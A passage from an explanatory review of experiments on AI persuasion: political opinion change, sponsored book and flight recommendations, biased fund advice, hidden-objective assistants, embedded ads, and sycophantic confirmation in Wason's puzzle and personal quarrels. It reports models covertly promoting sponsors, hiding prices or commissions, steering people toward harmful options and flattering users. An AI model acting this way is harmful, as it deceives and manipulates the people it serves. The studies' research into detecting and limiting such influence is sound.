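That rate doesn't hold for conspiracy theories. The short replies in *Just the Facts* contained about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, so at 0.3 points per claim they should have changed beliefs by about 2.5 points less than the long ones. They did slightly better instead, and the 95% interval, from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better, excludes a shortfall that large. One likely reason is that those participants had already told the model what their belief rested on, so a few well-chosen facts were enough. On a policy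 question, the model has no information about which consideration will matter to the user, so making more claims gives it more chances to include one that does.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a further 1.6 points of opinion change. But developers' later training could have a larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, though Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in size. They estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

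The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The more successful method used a second model, called a reward model, which learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the user. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 replies, and the user saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points on average. One of them, the small Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to 9, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without a large company's resources could therefore train a model to be this persuasive.

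Training the models only to imitate persuasive conversations had no clear effect. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite when 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues. Training on persuasive arguments made a small model's texts more effective, by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. They had first trained their model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing the task, and their participants read texts instead of having a conversation. In the same experiment, texts by an ordinary GPT-4 moved people no more than neutral texts did. The best way to train a persuasive model is therefore still uncertain, and a capable model doesn't persuade people in every format.

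### What happened to accuracy

Changes that made the 2025 models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was asked to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same request lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Training with the reward model also lowered accuracy, but only by about 2 percentage points.

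False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. False claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehood seems to be a by-product, perhaps because a model under pressure to produce more supporting facts runs out of accurate ones.

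The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of the settings they had tried would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that nearly 30% of its claims would be false.

In experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. Facts about policy were more persuasive than talk of the candidates' characters, according to the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, 2025). In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents.

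Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia, see a risk that AI persuasion will exploit gaps in what models "know" and spread errors unevenly, even when the models are told to be truthful. A company could therefore give its assistant the same instructions for every party and still send voters on one side less accurate information. The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so the experiments don't show how voters would respond to an assistant whose purpose they didn't know.

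### Models against human persuaders

If the number of claims matters so much, a model should have an advantage over a person, who needs time to think and type. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with people likely to be persuasive. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public chatted with either one of these persuaders or a model, and the researchers didn't tell them which.

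| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies was reliably more persuasive than the models' average.

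The debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

This comparison changed length and speed together, so it can't show that claims alone were responsible. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, however, the average number of claims was a very good predictor of persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular person, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The first two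 would mean that people are responding to the arguments, while the third would be a poor reason to change one's mind. The experiments don't yet show which explanation is right.

A pooled analysis of earlier research seems to contradict this result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be half a point. The comparison was with human persuaders, so the models could still have changed people's opinions.

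The studies also gave the models little chance to use their speed. Seven of the 12 comparisons involved a single written message, which a person has time to research and revise. Several used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The average also hides large differences between results, and chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, topic and format together, the models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis fitted five factors to 12 results, and format alone made no significant difference.

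The two findings are therefore compatible. In the older studies, which mostly tested single messages, models were about as persuasive as people. Newer models were about as persuasive as coached debaters when held to human limits on length and speed. They were more persuasive than the debaters in long text conversations where they had no such limits and were instructed to supply information. The debaters also had to compose every message on the spot, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A campaigner with prepared answers might do better.

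### Tailoring the argument and the tone

Tailoring an assistant's replies to what a user says probably matters a great deal. In *Just the Facts*, the model answered the specific evidence each believer gave, which a general leaflet about conspiracy theories couldn't have done. The evidence is much weaker for tailoring replies to who the user is, where the model receives a profile of them.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising arguments. They gave models the user's initial opinion and reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Earlier papers had similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between GPT-4's targeted and untargeted messages.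 *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one.

A widely cited exception is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West in which participants debated GPT-4 or a human. Dalmiere and colleagues report that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human opponent without it. That comparison changes both the opponent and the access to personal information, so it doesn't measure the effect of the information alone. Personal information provided beforehand may also add little in a conversation, because users reveal much of what matters to them in their own messages.

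A model can persuade people with a fluent, well-stated case even if it hasn't worked out what they think or tailored the case to them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader tried to win another player over to one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. In the first version, the other player was a program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. But when people replaced the program, o3 was more persuasive overall than the human persuaders.

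Developers can adjust an assistant's tone more easily than a user's profile. Wu and colleagues varied the detail and confidence of AI answers in an experiment. The detailed answers had more facts, statistics and named sources. Confidence ranged from hedges such as "might" to phrases such as "without a doubt". Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers still shifted people's ratings towards the AI's position, but led fewer people to cross the midpoint and change sides. People were more likely to move away from the AI's position when the answers were hesitant.

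A developer who counted only how many people switched sides could therefore underestimate the influence of an overconfident assistant. Participants read single answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant keeps the same tone through a long conversation.

### Influence without an argument

An assistant can also influence people while they write. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how their text might continue. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. People's posts, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, leaned towards the side their assistant favoured.

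The assistant suggested a few words at a time, which the writer kept, changed or ignored, rather than presenting a case and asking the writer to accept it. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people who argue for a position tend to move towards it, even when someone else chose the position for them. Accepting the assistant's suggestions may have a similar effect, because the writer ends up with a text under their own name that says something they might not have said alone.

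In later experiments on contested social issues, including the death penalty, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that people's attitudes shifted more when they wrote with an AI assistant's biased suggestions than when they saw similar content as ordinary text. The effect therefore can't come only from reading the reasons in the suggestions. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

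Warnings can work in conversations, though results there have been mixed too. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, reading the chatbot's instructions beforehand roughly halved its effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's, the message about political bias reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can look back at its claims and discount them, but a writer who learns afterwards that writing suggestions were biased would have to work out which of their own sentences they would have written anyway. A tester would also find that bias hard to spot, since each suggestion is only a few ordinary words and the bias may show only across hundreds of them.

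## How assistants steer what people choose and buy

When the student asks a shop's assistant for a laptop, the assistant picks a few of the forty in the catalogue, puts them in order and writes a few lines about each. Any of these steps can change what she buys. The shop could have the assistant leave out the cheapest laptop, show a more profitable one first, or call one "perfect for long days on campus" and the next "a decent basic option". Shops have always chosen which products to display and in what order, but an assistant can also write a new description for each customer. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the descriptions mattered far more than the order.

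### Placement compared with wording

Earlier shopping experiments with chatbots mostly used narrow laboratory tasks or choices between two options. Salvi and colleagues gave 2,012 e-book readers in the United States a catalogue of 5,495 titles, priced from about $3 to $10, and had each reader choose one book to receive afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. A reader who ignored all promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

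One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other participants chatted with one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b), which searched the catalogue and recommended books from the results.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
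| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat added 4.4 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34.4 points. The catalogue and the display were the same, so this difference must come from what the models wrote. All five models were about equally effective.

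Placement may matter more for products such as phone chargers, where a buyer may take the first acceptable one, than for novels, which people often browse. The experiment also didn't test what happens when models search for sponsored books, because the software assigned sponsorship at random after each search.

The detection score combines whether people noticed a bias with how accurately they identified the sponsored books. After choosing, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the model was openly persuasive, 22.3% of people reported a bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives an average score of 0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%.

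Hiding the promotion cut its gain over chance by about half, from 41 points to 21, while the share of people who reported a bias fell to 14.6%. A company that wanted its promotion to go unnoticed would have to accept fewer sales, at least with these models.

### How the models promoted a book

Salvi and colleagues read a sample of conversations and listed eleven techniques the models had used. They then had three other models check all 1,207 persuasive conversations for these techniques, and counted a technique only when all three agreed. They compared the descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books within each conversation.

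When the models were openly persuasive, they used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often, and added praise that nobody could verify from the catalogue 43 points more often. Outright false claims were rare, with a difference of 3 points. The models made the other books less appealing by adding caveats or warnings 55 points more often, and by describing them flatly, with no reason to be interested, 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

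Playing down the alternatives had the strongest association with readers choosing a sponsored book. Readers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose one when the model gave caveats about every alternative and never about the sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 11.8 points for links to the reader's tastes. Superlatives were too common for the researchers to tell whether they helped. The researchers didn't assign the techniques at random, so these associations may partly arise because readers who already like the sound of the sponsored book give the model more material for promoting it.

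Facts seem to have mattered less here than in the political experiments, since the models used less analytical language for sponsored books than for the others. That may be because a novel offers few facts to check, in which case facts would matter more for a laptop. The lack of checkable facts also makes the promotion hard to spot from a single answer. For example, "This one starts slowly" is an ordinary remark about a novel and may be true. A tester would have to compare the assistant's descriptions of the same book with and without sponsorship.

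### Whether people stood by their choice

Participants could keep their chosen book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real interest, since people who had merely given in would have taken the dollar more often.

However, most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, though the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few of them can have cared much about which book they chose. The result would look the same if readers had been equally happy with a dozen titles and took the one the model praised. The assistant would then have settled a choice that their taste left open, much as a buyer's taste in wine leaves open a range of acceptable prices for a bottle.

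The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points with neutral chat placement, but hardly changed in the search group. If 35 people in 100 had kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means that about one in seven of them changed their mind. Most people therefore stayed with their choice after disclosure, which is some evidence that they accepted the influence. But participants couldn't swap their book for another, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have switched.

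Salvi and colleagues note that they tested one cheap kind of product in a single session. They also asked participants not to look books up elsewhere, which real shoppers can do. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *ChatGPT boosts e-commerce traffic but lags in sales conversion, study finds*, visitors who reached online shops through ChatGPT were less likely to buy than visitors from any other channel except paid social media. The researchers who compared these channels say people often check ChatGPT's recommendations on other sites first. Some of these visitors may have bought the recommended product later by another route, so a low rate of immediate purchases doesn't mean they ignored the advice. But promotion might be more effective outside the experiment, because a real advertiser would match products to customers instead of choosing them at random.

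### When the promoted option is worse

Because the sponsored books were as good as the rest, the book experiment can't show whether promotion left anyone worse off. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a correct answer. Participants decided how much of a fictional income to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. Before any rise or fall in the index, a payment of x is therefore worth:

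Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97

Fund A is better for payments below about 66.7, and Fund B is better for payments above that. For example, a payment of 45 is worth 39.1 in A and 37.8 in B, while a payment of 100 is worth 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B. The index multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so market movements don't change which fund is better, and no investor could reasonably prefer the other one out of caution or boldness.

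Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better of two funds. Others consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had information on how much they were investing and what both funds charged. The chatbot promoted one of the funds, chosen at random. Another group received advice from a fellow participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
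|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot with no stated owner increased good choices by about 24 points or reduced them by about 29, depending on which fund it was instructed to favour. It was equally competent in both cases. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials.

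The stakes were very small, however. At the experiment's average returns, someone who invested 100 units per period would lose about 6 pence by choosing the worse fund, so few people had a good reason to do the sums. They might check advice about a pension more carefully, because a small difference in fees adds up over decades.

The chatbot also influenced people more than the human advisers did. A smaller group of people who reported working as financial advisers had more influence than the other human advisers, but still less than the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues tentatively suggest that the chatbot's arguments were more persuasive. But they used GPT-5 mini to measure persuasiveness, and the same model had written the chatbot's advice, so it may have rated its own style highly.

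In an earlier experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical scenarios about either purchases or emotional difficulties, such as conflicts with other people. Each scenario had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. The harmful purchases included excessive products and ones designed to make the buyer dependent. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again.

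One assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and a third had a hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics for achieving it.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional | Switched to the best option, financial | Switched to the best option, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
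| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. In its abstract, the rates of harmful financial switches are 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden objective, a gap of about 27 points instead of 33.

Adding the list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough, but with about 40 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit from the tactics. A capable model may also use such tactics without being given a list. Either way, a tester who searched a system prompt for words like "guilt" or "urgency" could miss an instruction that works just as well without them.

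Most participants found all the assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% said so about the one with a hidden objective, compared with 97.5% for the helpful one. Without being asked, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, and this rose to 28.9% when the assistant had the list of tactics. Fewer than 10% did so in the emotional scenarios.

The emotional results depend on what the researchers considered best. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend might do well to vent for an evening and apologise the next day. The choices were also hypothetical. No group made them without an assistant, so the experiment can't show how much the helpful assistant improved on people's own judgment.

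### What ordinary assistants do to spending

In all these experiments, the assistants that steered people had instructions to promote something. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) also tested ChatGPT and Gemini without such instructions. Its 265 participants each got €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary online search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items.

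People who used any of the assistants spent more on average than people who used search. The increase was largest, at more than €1, with the assistant instructed to raise spending. The items assistant users bought didn't have better customer ratings. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to which products each tool showed. Amazon's search tends to show best-selling products, while the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more. Training alone could make a chatbot favour such brands.

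This is the best evidence here that an assistant can change what people buy without being told to, but each group had only about 66 people, and customer ratings are a rough measure of quality. A €12 T-shirt and an €8 one can have the same rating even if the first lasts twice as long. The participants who used AI reported less trust and found the task harder than those who used search, so greater trust in the assistant can't explain their extra spending.

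### Advertisements inside the answer

An assistant can also promote products to people who aren't shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that wrote advertisements into its answers. It identified the topic of each request, inferred a profile of the user from their messages, and picked one of ten products linked to the topic. It then mentioned the product wherever it seemed relevant. For instance, someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get one that recommended a particular calorie-tracking app.

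In one study, researchers told 179 people that they were studying a chatbot's personality. Participants completed everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, using either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of people shown advertisements noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Of the six versions, participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements the most credible and helpful. Once participants learned about the advertising, they described it as manipulative and intrusive.

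With about 30 people per version, these ratings are imprecise. The experiment shows that people can like answers containing advertisements without recognising the advertisements. It doesn't show whether the advertisements sold anything, because it didn't measure purchases and only seven people clicked on any link in the answers.

Standard tests of ability would have given a developer little warning. When Tang and colleagues gave the advertising instructions to a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, its score fell from 64.6% to 62.2% on a broad knowledge test and from 29.3% to 28.9% on hard math problems. But when GPT-4o graded open-ended answers, it scored the advertising version lower in every category. The people who used the GPT-4o version preferred the answers with advertisements, so these grades would have been a poor guide to their reaction.

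Real advertising in assistants has so far been more separate from the answers. Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023 (Tang and Shin, 2026, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*). Google and OpenAI have since experimented with ads in their chatbots, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose which ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. In May 2026 OpenAI was rolling out ads in ChatGPT and said they would not alter ChatGPT's replies.

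If OpenAI keeps to that policy, the 61.2% result in the book experiment isn't a forecast for ChatGPT. The closest comparison is the chat that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, where 26.8% of people chose one. Even that chat gave sponsored books a place among its recommendations, which the policy would rule out. The gap between the two figures shows how much a company might gain by abandoning the policy, so outsiders have a reason to check the assistant's answers as well as the advertisements around them.

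### When a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's

A company might instead mention its sponsors in the system prompt without specifying how much weight the model should give them. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in this situation. It examined only the models' outputs, so its results show how the models tend to behave, not whether that behavior changes what users choose.

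In the main test, a model acted as a flight-booking assistant. Its system prompt encouraged but didn't require it to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. A simulated customer asked which of two flights to take, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and 48.6% of customers who seemed poorer.

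Wu and colleagues also tested other kinds of conflict. When the customer asked to book with a particular airline, GPT-5.1 suggested a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. Qwen 3 Next left out prices in about a quarter of the comparisons where the price would have made the sponsored flight look bad. Claude 4.5 Opus had a low rate of sponsored recommendations in the main test, but in the disclosure test it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. A model's score on one of these tests therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another.

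Promoting a partner airline can be acceptable. Human travel agents do it, and a wealthy customer might not mind the higher fare. Hiding the price or the commission is more objectionable, because the customer then can't judge the recommendation.

The models' behaviour also depends on how firmly the company words its instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro often did not follow the mild suggestion in the flight test. When Salvi and colleagues explicitly told both models to persuade people to choose sponsored books, they were about as effective as the other models. A developer who tested only the mild wording could conclude that a model protects its users, even though a shop could undo that protection with a firmer system prompt.

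### Labels and warnings

The usual remedy for hidden promotion is to disclose it. In the labelled version of the book experiment, participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and every sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label. Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or labels.

Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance, but the labels may still have had an effect. Their standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. The two groups also took part in separate studies two weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable than one within a single experiment. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen sponsored books.

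The labels may have had so little effect because much of the promotion consisted of making the *other* books sound dull, and those descriptions had no labels. The models also sometimes presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of quality. When the researchers explained the whole experiment, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the labelled group, as it did in the groups without labels. People in the labelled group seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

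Greubel and colleagues tested a vaguer disclosure. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank would earn a bonus if they chose a particular fund, but not which one. The disclosure made no clear difference, whether the chatbot was promoting the better fund or the worse one (see the table of results). Someone who knows that an adviser may be biased, but not in which direction, can't easily correct for the bias. They can only trust the advice less or work out the answer themselves, which many people came to the chatbot to avoid.

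Users also have to notice a label before it can help them. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, a blue "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement. About half of the people shown the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop, which suggests that an assistant should be able to explain and switch off its advertising within the conversation. The labels still made people trust the chatbot less.

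In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's political experiment, telling people what the assistant was trying to do worked better than attaching a label. Nobody has run the same comparison for shopping. A shopping disclosure might read, "This assistant has been told to recommend Laptop B and to be less enthusiastic about the others." Companies are unlikely to volunteer this, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

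Other remedies don't depend on the user. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the system that recommends products from the company's commercial goals, or having independent auditors inspect system prompts. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in their shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. None of these experiments tested whether such measures would change what people buy.

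### Training the user

Another approach is to teach people how language models work, in the hope that they will judge advice more carefully. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers and chooses between replies to earn a higher score. Some examples show how a model can learn to use emotional appeals or tailor a message to its reader.

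The researchers had 274 Americans either play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a cause, and the third helped people choose a hotel while promoting certain "featured" ones. People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted than people who had watched the video. If half of the video group had gone along with the chatbot, that would mean about 37% of the game group did.

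The true effect could be much larger or almost nothing, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99. The participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money. In the untrained group, people who agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause offered $61 on average, which few would pay in real life. The game had also just shown its players examples of manipulation, so some may have guessed what the next task was testing. Fan and colleagues found that neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it explained the effect, so it isn't clear which part of the game was responsible.

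The game made people more resistant to all three chatbots, including the one raising money for children. Trained participants who did pay gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, which suggests somewhat better judgment, but the researchers treat general resistance as a possible drawback. If the game had the same effect on the student, an assistant's praise would be less likely to persuade her to buy a laptop, but she might also dismiss the true figure about its battery. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the game, so the experiment doesn't show whether the resistance lasts.

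## What agreeable advice does to judgments and decisions

In most of the shopping and political experiments, researchers told the assistant which product or opinion to promote. An assistant can also change a decision without being told to promote anything, by agreeing with what the user already thinks. Suppose the student has shouted at her flatmate for leaving the kitchen messy the night before her exam. She asks an assistant whether she should apologise first, and adds that he started it. If the assistant replies that she had every right to speak up, she may decide to wait for his apology.

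Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user. Training probably causes some of it, because people who grade sample answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. An assistant that promotes Laptop B pushes everyone towards it, but a sycophantic assistant would reassure both the student and the flatmate about whatever each already preferred. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so researchers have to compare people according to what they preferred at the start.

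### How one answer can harden or soften a leaning

Suppose the student is 60% sure her flatmate was in the wrong, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The assistant gives three reasons in her favour. She thinks each reason is twice as likely to come up if she is right as if she is wrong, so each one doubles her odds. After all three, her odds are 12 to 1, and she is 92% sure.

Her arithmetic is sound only if the assistant would have answered differently if she had been in the wrong. A sycophantic assistant would have found three reasons in her favor either way, so its reasons are not evidence, and she should have stayed at 60%.

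The same answer could also make her less sure, even though three of its four reasons support her. If she had already thought of those three, which is why she blamed him, hearing them again changes nothing. But she hadn't considered the fourth, that he may not have known about the exam, and it halves her odds to 0.75, or 43%. People are more likely to have overlooked the reasons against their own side, so a few opposing points can outweigh many familiar ones.

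Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out the hardening case mathematically. They imagine a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot their best guess and gets back an example chosen to fit it. The user wrongly assumes that the example is a fair sample of reality. Averaged over many such users, belief in any explanation is the same after the example as before it:

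average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is an explanation, d₀ is what the user knew at the start and d₁ is the chatbot's example. If 60% of users initially favour explanation A and 40% favour B, the split stays at 60 to 40 however long they chat, but each user becomes surer of their own guess because they keep seeing examples that suit it. The model produces this effect without assuming that anyone is vain or engages in wishful thinking. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which the user also proposes a bolder version of the idea each time the chatbot approves, until even an ideal reasoner confidently holds a delusion.

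Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even. A natural first guess is "rising by two", and the sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, so someone who sees it learns nothing about which is right.

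| How the model chose new sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth version, the researchers told the model to praise participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions on how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule. The choice of sequences therefore seems to have done more harm than the praise. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they had learned that they didn't know it.

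About 16% of the people in the random group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the model confirmed. Even if everyone who dropped out of the random group had failed, its success rate would still be about 25%. A more serious limit is that solving Wason's puzzle depends on seeing examples that contradict the obvious guess, so an assistant that withholds them withholds nearly everything useful. That is less likely to be true when someone asks about taxes or savings. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI.

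### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied conflicts like the student's in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), and published a journal version with an additional experiment under the same title in 2026. They were interested in approval of the user as well as agreement with what the user says. An assistant can flatter users while contradicting them, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

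The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so developers have since replaced many of them. Their measure was:

endorsement rate = replies that approve ÷ (replies that approve + replies that disapprove)

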